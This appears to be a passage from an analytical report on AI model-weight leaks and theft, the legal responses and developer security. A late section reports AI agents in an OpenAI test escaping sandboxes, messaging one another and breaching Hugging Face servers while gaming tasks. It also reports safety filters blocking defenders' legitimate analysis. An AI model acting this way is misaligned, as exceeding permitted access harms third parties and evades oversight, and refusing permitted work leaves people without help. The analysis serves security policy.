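The effect of action at the source is also harder to isolate. France could serve as a comparison for Germany because French viewers did not use kino.to. Scene releases spread to every country, so a raid on release groups leaves no similar population unaffected. Researchers have to compare the weeks before and after the raid, when different films and games were coming out. Studies that estimate the monetary value of an early copy avoid this problem, but they measure the effect of when leaks and cracks appear, not the effect of police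 action.

A better test would follow individual titles. Researchers could take games due for release around the date of a raid, record when the first working pirated copy of each appeared, and compare their sales with those of similar games launched a few months earlier. The dates of most releases are public, so researchers would mainly need the publishers' sales data.

For now, the case for acting at the source is strongest for new works that earn their money quickly and that few people can crack. Delaying piracy of these works by even two weeks is valuable, although copy protection has a better record of achieving this than arrests do. For works already in circulation, only action against distribution can help, and blocking many sites at once looks more useful than closing them one at a time. Blocking is also easier to repeat, which matters because most of the measured effects began to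 fade within weeks.

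## Leaks and thefts of AI model weights, and the legal response

Three leaks of model weights are well documented: NovelAI's in 2022, Meta's in 2023 and the French company Mistral's in 2024. The files spread within days, much as cracked games do, and no one is publicly known to have been charged over them. US prosecutors have since charged several AI company insiders, but for taking other secrets, such as chip designs. How the law would treat someone who stole a frontier model's weights is therefore partly a guess, based on those cases and the wording of statutes.

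### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI sells a subscription service that writes stories and generates images. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, an intruder stole source code and the model's weights from its code repositories. A torrent of roughly 50 gigabytes soon appeared on the message board 4chan. NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, so hobbyists already had software that could run the stolen version. They later merged it with other models, and those merged models would have survived even if every copy of the original file had been deleted. NovelAI announced the breach and kept its service running.

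The leak of Meta's LLaMA language models began with people Meta had approved to receive the weights. Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later someone posted a torrent of all four sizes, about 220 gigabytes, on 4chan. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, with the stated aim of saving Meta bandwidth. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

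Meta said it would keep sharing models with researchers, and it sent takedown notices to sites that offered the files. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask about the leak. A month later Meta published Llama 2, the leaked model's successor, for anyone to download.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that the model was Mistral's. He said an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Mensch did not publicly name the customer or demand the file's removal, but he suggested on the download page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

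None of these leaks needed a cracker, because the weights had no copy protection. Anyone with the file already had the kind of unprotected copy that a release group works to produce. Only NovelAI's leak involved a break-in, while Meta and Mistral had given the file to outsiders. Meta's and Mistral's mild reactions are probably weak evidence of how a developer would respond to losing a frontier model, because Mistral had moved on to newer models and Meta was about to give away a better one.

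Leaks like LLaMA's become public because the leaker wants other people to have the file, but a company or government that stole a model for its own use would keep quiet. The victim may keep quiet too. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) reports that in early 2023 a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an internal staff forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its employees, but the public learned of the breach from the press more than a year later. Prosecutors did not allege a theft of weights in any of the 2026 cases described below, but this is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen.

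### The Google files Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. By the following spring he had transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to prosecutors quoted in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

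Prosecutors presented 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Nobody could run a Google model with these files, but the files might help someone build the kind of machine that trains one. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports a prosecutor's claim that the files would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

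Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by reproducing Google's technology with some changes. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks. But according to The Wire China, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

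A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. A new indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage counts failed

In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused Ding an acquittal or a new trial, but he put off deciding whether Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). The espionage counts required that intent, unlike the trade-secret counts.

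The prosecution had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the autumn of 2023. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. A prosecutor replied that a jury could find Ding had formed the plan as early as May 2022.

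The December download came late enough to match the evidence of intent, but Chhabria said the government had never argued to the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but kept the seven theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He said the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted to make money off the government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal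 After IP Theft Trial*).

The espionage offence would still fit someone who stole weights on a foreign government's instructions. It fits much less well when an engineer copies a model first and looks for a buyer later, unless prosecutors charge the later handover as a separate crime. Prosecutors can partly address this by drafting better indictments, but it will often be hard to prove what an employee intended on the day of the copying, especially if the employee had not yet decided what to do with the model.

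### A year in prison, then sanctions on the investors

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the same prison term but puts the fine at $25,000. The sentence may have been a day short of a year because of Ding's nationality, since a full-year sentence for a theft offence can make a foreign citizen's deportation almost automatic.

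Ding's sentence is a little shorter than the final sentences of the two engineers who gave their employers' programs to DrinkOrDie. In this case, taking an AI company's secrets did not bring a heavier penalty than leaking unreleased security software had two decades earlier. Ding is appealing.

On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on five businesses that no court had tried: Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds, and a company that one of the funds owns. It accused them of taking part in or supporting significant theft of American trade secrets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in these firms or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

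The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for such sanctions. The government first used it in February 2026, against Operation Zero, the broker that bought hacking tools from Peter Williams, and against Operation Zero's Russian owner and an affiliated company (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

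Sanctions require neither custody of a suspect nor proof beyond reasonable doubt, the two requirements that slowed the piracy cases. They are a weak remedy, however. A ban on American investment might hurt a start-up that hopes to raise money in the United States, but it would have little effect on a state agency or a company with other backers, and either could keep running a stolen model.

### Allegations against other insiders

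In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, they allege that he put it inside toilet paper behind a television to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology. No court has ruled on the allegations. A recording could not contain a model's weights, though it might reveal how a company trains or protects them.

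Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports another case about chips. In February, prosecutors had charged two sisters who had worked at Google, and one sister's husband, with stealing secrets about the processor in Google's Pixel phones and destroying evidence.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which they put many questions to the model and train their own on its answers. The White House has accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Distillation may break a service's terms of use, but it produces an imitation of the model rather than a copy of its weights.

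### Weights as trade secrets

Trade-secret law fits unpublished weights well. The federal definition covers technical information in any form, so it doesn't matter whether a person wrote the numbers. Selling access to a model doesn't reveal its weights, since customers receive only its answers.

According to The Wire China, Ding's lawyers said the material he copied was personal notes to help him remember his work. The jury convicted him anyway, and an engineer caught with a file of weights could hardly make the same argument. A defendant might do better to dispute whether the developer took reasonable steps to protect the file. A developer could easily show this if it let only a few staff copy the weights. If it gave them to many customers or researchers, it would have to rely on its contracts with them.

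Other laws fill some of the gaps. An outsider who breaks into a server commits a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whatever the files contain. The Act is much less useful against insiders, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not violate it merely by misusing files they are entitled to open. An insider who posts weights out of principle or spite may also lack the economic motive that trade-secret theft requires.

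Publication is the larger problem, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes generally known. In 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could unlock DVDs, spread across the internet. The industry body that licensed the DVD encryption sued Andrew Bunner, one of many people who had reposted the program, and won an order to take it down. A California appeals court reversed the order in 2004, because so many people had copied the program before the first hearing that the encryption was probably no longer secret.

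The court added that posting a secret online need not destroy its secrecy if the posting is obscure or quickly removed. The first few hours after a leak of weights are therefore especially important. The person who stole the weights stays liable, since the theft was complete before anyone published the file. But a stranger who downloads the file months later, when thousands of others have it, probably isn't liable under trade-secret law. Federal law lets a judge order the seizure of property without warning to stop a secret from spreading, but only in extraordinary circumstances and only if the owner can say where the copy is.

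### Copyright and takedown notices

Copyright protection for model weights is doubtful. US copyright protects original expression by a human author. Engineers write the training code and choose the data, but no person picks the values of the weights. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers in small steps to improve the model's predictions. The expense of training does not make the weights copyrightable, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not make a work original.

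Developers can reply that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers produced by a machine. I don't find the comparison convincing, because a compiler translates instructions that a programmer wrote and so preserves the programmer's expression in another form, while training doesn't translate anything the developer wrote. A better argument is that people make creative choices when they select data and shape a model's behaviour, although it is hard to point to those choices in the finished numbers. American courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

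If copyright does not protect model weights, most of the charges that worked against release groups fail. Criminal infringement, circumventing copy protection and pre-release distribution are all offences that require a copyrighted work. If source code leaked with the weights, as it did at NovelAI, prosecutors could still rely on any copyright in that code.

Doubt about whether the copyright in model weights is valid matters less, at first, for takedown notices. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner tells a website that a file infringes, and a site that removes it promptly avoids liability. The site doesn't have to settle the question of validity, so most comply. GitHub removed a script that downloaded LLaMA's weights after Meta sent such a notice, though the script did not contain the weights.

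The uploader can object with a counter-notice. The site may then restore the file after about two weeks unless the company sues, and a lawsuit would open the copyright to challenge. A company that knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can owe damages, but honest uncertainty about an open legal question probably wouldn't count as a knowingly false claim.

Trade-secret law has no procedure like copyright's for getting a file removed quickly. Websites are also generally immune from civil claims over what their users post. Intellectual property claims are an exception, but Congress specified in 2016 that the federal civil trade-secret law does not count as intellectual property for this purpose. A developer with a sound trade-secret claim may therefore need a doubtful copyright claim to get the file removed quickly enough to preserve it. Neither claim removes copies shared by torrent,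 because those are on the users' own computers.

### When a developer must report a theft

A developer whose model weights are leaked or stolen might not have to report it to California. The state's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if an engineer copied a frontier model to a private drive, that alone would not trigger the duty.

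SB 53 does more about prevention by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers that break their own published rules face penalties of up to $1 million.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law. It counted the theft or accidental release of weights as a safety incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, and it gave developers 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act keeps the 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. If it also adopts California's definition of an incident, a theft that has injured nobody would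 not count as one.

Several leading developers have signed Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, even if no one has been injured. That seems the better rule for a stolen file, because police have the best chance of recovering it before the thief makes a second copy.

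## Whether control at the source could hold frontier model weights

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, usually don't release the weights, so their customers have no file to copy, unlike people who buy films or games. Raids on release groups had only brief effects, partly because the surviving groups could buy the next game on the day it went on sale. The weights of a closed frontier model aren't for sale, so rival groups have nothing to copy unless someone with access leaks the file.

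Arrests in the piracy cases did not remove the copies already in circulation. A pirated game does most of its damage in the first few weeks, but a leaked model could do harm for years, because whoever has the file can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The police may also be unable to arrest anyone if the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

### A file that few people need to read

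RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives two reasons for guarding a model's weights in particular, rather than its design or training data. First, the weights are the product of every expensive step in training, so a thief who has them can skip those steps. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Second, the weights are easier to guard, because staff use them constantly but rarely need to read the whole file. A developer can therefore require staff to use software that runs the model without letting anyone copy the weights.

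The size of frontier models also helps, because they take up terabytes and a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte a second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail and badly hamper legitimate use.

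The claim that a frontier model has few holders is only partly true. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, AI companies' researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company with many customers also has to run copies in several data centres. Guarding the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train the next model, which can help a rival partly catch up without the file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can leak in a brief conversation.

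### A thousand people with a small chance each

Suppose *n* people are able to leak the weights, and each has a probability *p* of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

This is the same formula used for a game that several groups might crack, with employees in place of groups. The inputs in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* at AI companies.

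| People able to leak | Yearly chance for each | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 500 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 22.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

For small risks the formula is close to *n* × *p*, so halving *p* helps about as much as halving *n*. But a developer can cut *n* by changing permissions, whereas cutting *p* through prosecution depends on what employees expect to happen to them. Insiders have mostly received short sentences so far, and nobody has shown that these deter others. A tenfold cut in *n* is also much easier to imagine than a tenfold cut in *p*.

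Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to around the low tens. Others thought a reduction of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Requiring two people to approve any copying would in theory reduce the risk even more, because a leak would then need two willing people. With 1,000 people and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least two are willing in the same year is about 0.5%, a twentieth of the risk when one is enough. The true risk could be lower, because the two would have to find each other, or higher, because a busy colleague might approve a dishonest request without checking it.

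The weakest assumption is independence. Employees of one company live through the same layoffs, scandals and political disputes, so several might become willing at once, which would undermine the two-person rule in particular. Some failures don't depend on an employee's decision at all. If an intruder takes over the system that controls everyone's access, with yearly probability *s*, the total risk becomes

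1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *s* at 5%, cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 100 lowers the risk from 14.0% to 5.9%, and no further cut can bring it below 5%.

### Which attackers each security level should stop

RAND grades the security of model weights by the most capable attacker a system could probably withstand. For higher security levels, it recommends several independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

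| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attempts by more experienced hackers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in most of their standard operations | 4 |
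| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 |

Most of the people in the piracy cases would fall in the first three rows. Protection against insiders begins only at SL3, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

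The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. In the group's draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection and forbid anyone to work alone in the most sensitive areas. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

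Such a network suits a model that a company uses only for its own research. A model that serves paying customers has to be reachable from outside, and RAND thought companies would need new hardware to allow that access while meeting SL5.

### What developers said they could stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found promises to protect model weights in 11 companies' policies, but these promises are limited. According to the critical essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI claimed in 2025 that their security would keep extremists from stealing their weights. Only Anthropic said that it wanted to stop states, and only under a future standard. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4.

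Anthropic also narrowed its existing standard that May. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but a revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised, according to the company's policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

The exclusions still applied in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's 186-page document, reports that the protections target cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways in. The company listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. It redacted its caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

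*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. That looks slightly generous to Anthropic, because SL3 is supposed to cover insiders and Anthropic does not claim that its defences would stop sophisticated ones. An engineer who works with the weights every day is well placed to leak them and may well count as sophisticated. The threat of prosecution therefore matters more than usual for such insiders.

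Developers could decline to build models they can't secure. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

They have tightened access instead. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company then reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic didn't publish how many accounts still have that access, so outsiders can't put its *n* into the formula.

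An incident that same month shows how much easier a hosted model is to control than a leaked file. Contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. They had access for about two weeks, but Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic could not have done this if they had taken the weights.

Governments can also order a model's suspension. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with more safeguards, within days of its release.

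### When the intruder is a model

A person who considers leaking weights might fear prison, but in July 2026 it was AI models that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could exploit software flaws and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models ran as many separate agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to get online and leave each other messages, and then searched other companies' systems for answers to their tasks.

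Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. These accounts describe the theft of credentials and data, not weights, but agents that can get this far into their developer's systems while looking for test answers plausibly threaten the weights too.

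Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Criminal hacking charges normally require a person who meant to gain access, and there may not have been one in this case. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. Investigations and lawsuits can make a company more careful, but the threat of punishment does not deter the models themselves.

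Training does influence it, and here it may have made things worse. OpenAI found that a model had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part.

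The remedies OpenAI found were technical. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT service. An automated monitor that reads models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI was not running it on these tests. Staff had also missed chances to act. One team saw agents using the message board in late May, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to the same activity, but those on call decided not to stop the test.

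Models change both inputs to the insider formula. A developer may run millions of agent sessions a year. If the agent in each session had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to take the weights, there would be a 63% chance of at least one attempt in a million sessions. The sessions aren't independent, because copies of one model share the same tendencies and these agents passed on each other's discoveries. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that act against their developers' intentions as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their draft has no measures specifically for it.

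Human thieves can use the same abilities. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If that is right, a criminal SL3 is supposed to stop may soon have some of the skills SL4 was designed to counter. States would keep their other advantages, such as spies, money and patience.

### How long a secured model stays ahead

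Even perfect security preserves a model's lead only until another developer builds one as capable. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trail the frontier by months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures.

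The cost of using a given level of ability also falls quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. If work costs *C* on a new model, it should cost about

*C* × 13^(−*m*/12)

after *m* months. At that rate the cost halves roughly every three months, and work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. All of these figures concern the cost of running models. They suggest how soon an ability becomes cheap after someone offers it, but not how soon a rival can train a model that has it.

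Suppose open-weight models match a secured model nine months after it is finished. A thief who steals it on the first day gains nine months over waiting, but only three if the theft comes six months later. With the 9.5% yearly risk from the table, the expected loss is about 10 days of lead. If the gap is 18 months, the expected loss is about 39 days, nearly four times as much, because there is more time for a leak and an early leak gives the thief a longer lead. These figures average many cases in which nothing leaks with a few in which the thief gains most of the lead. They suggest a developer should spend far more on guarding a model with a long lead than one that competitors are about to match.

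Rivals can also shorten the gap through distillation. In September Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accused of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. As developers block distillation and other easier routes to a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive, much as users of a closed piracy site moved to another. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* attributes the point about weight theft to Anthropic itself.

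### Are a few months worth protecting?

People who want developers to guard weights closely can accept all of these figures. Their best argument is that the first months matter most when a model has a new, dangerous ability. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic held it back from general release and launched a programme to secure critical software. An early leak would have given attackers the same tool before software makers could fix the flaws. Delaying a leak is more useful here than it is for a game, because defenders can use the time to make the leaked copy less harmful.

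The gap between frontier and open-weight models might also grow. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with companies close to automating AI research, which could use their best models to build better ones without selling access to them. A state that stole such a model could try to do the same. *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists still worse outcomes, in which a state uses a stolen model to establish lasting totalitarian rule, or a model copies itself out of its developer's control. These scenarios are speculative, but they would be very hard to reverse, and SL5 facilities take years to build, so waiting for clear evidence of the danger could mean starting too late.

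The opposing case is that a developer has to prevent theft every year, because a single theft is enough to lose control of the weights. On the illustrative numbers, a company with 1,000 trusted people has a 39% chance of a leak within five years, before counting outside attackers. Developers themselves say that no company can yet reliably stop a capable state, the thief that advocates of close guarding worry about most. Companies have a better chance of stopping criminals, but criminals can wait for an open-weight equivalent. OpenAI wrote in August that open models would "soon" match the abilities its agents had shown. The blogger who summarised Anthropic's report thinks the open-weight GLM 5.3 already equals Mythos 5, but cites no test.

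Restrictions on frontier models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, the leading models' safety filters blocked the work. The staff instead ran an open-weight model on their own computers. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies it as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The US government was considering a ban on open-weight models at the time. The episode is a good argument against such a ban, but a weaker one against guarding closed weights, because OpenAI later solved the problem by giving Hugging Face less restricted access to its models.

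The argument that control is futile is convincing for a model that open-weight developers will match within a few months, and for any plan to keep an ability secret indefinitely. It is much less convincing for the first months of a model like Mythos. Keeping the weights secure for even six months justifies considerable expense and inconvenience if software makers use that time to fix most of the flaws the model can find. If they fix few of them, the delay mostly postpones the attacks.
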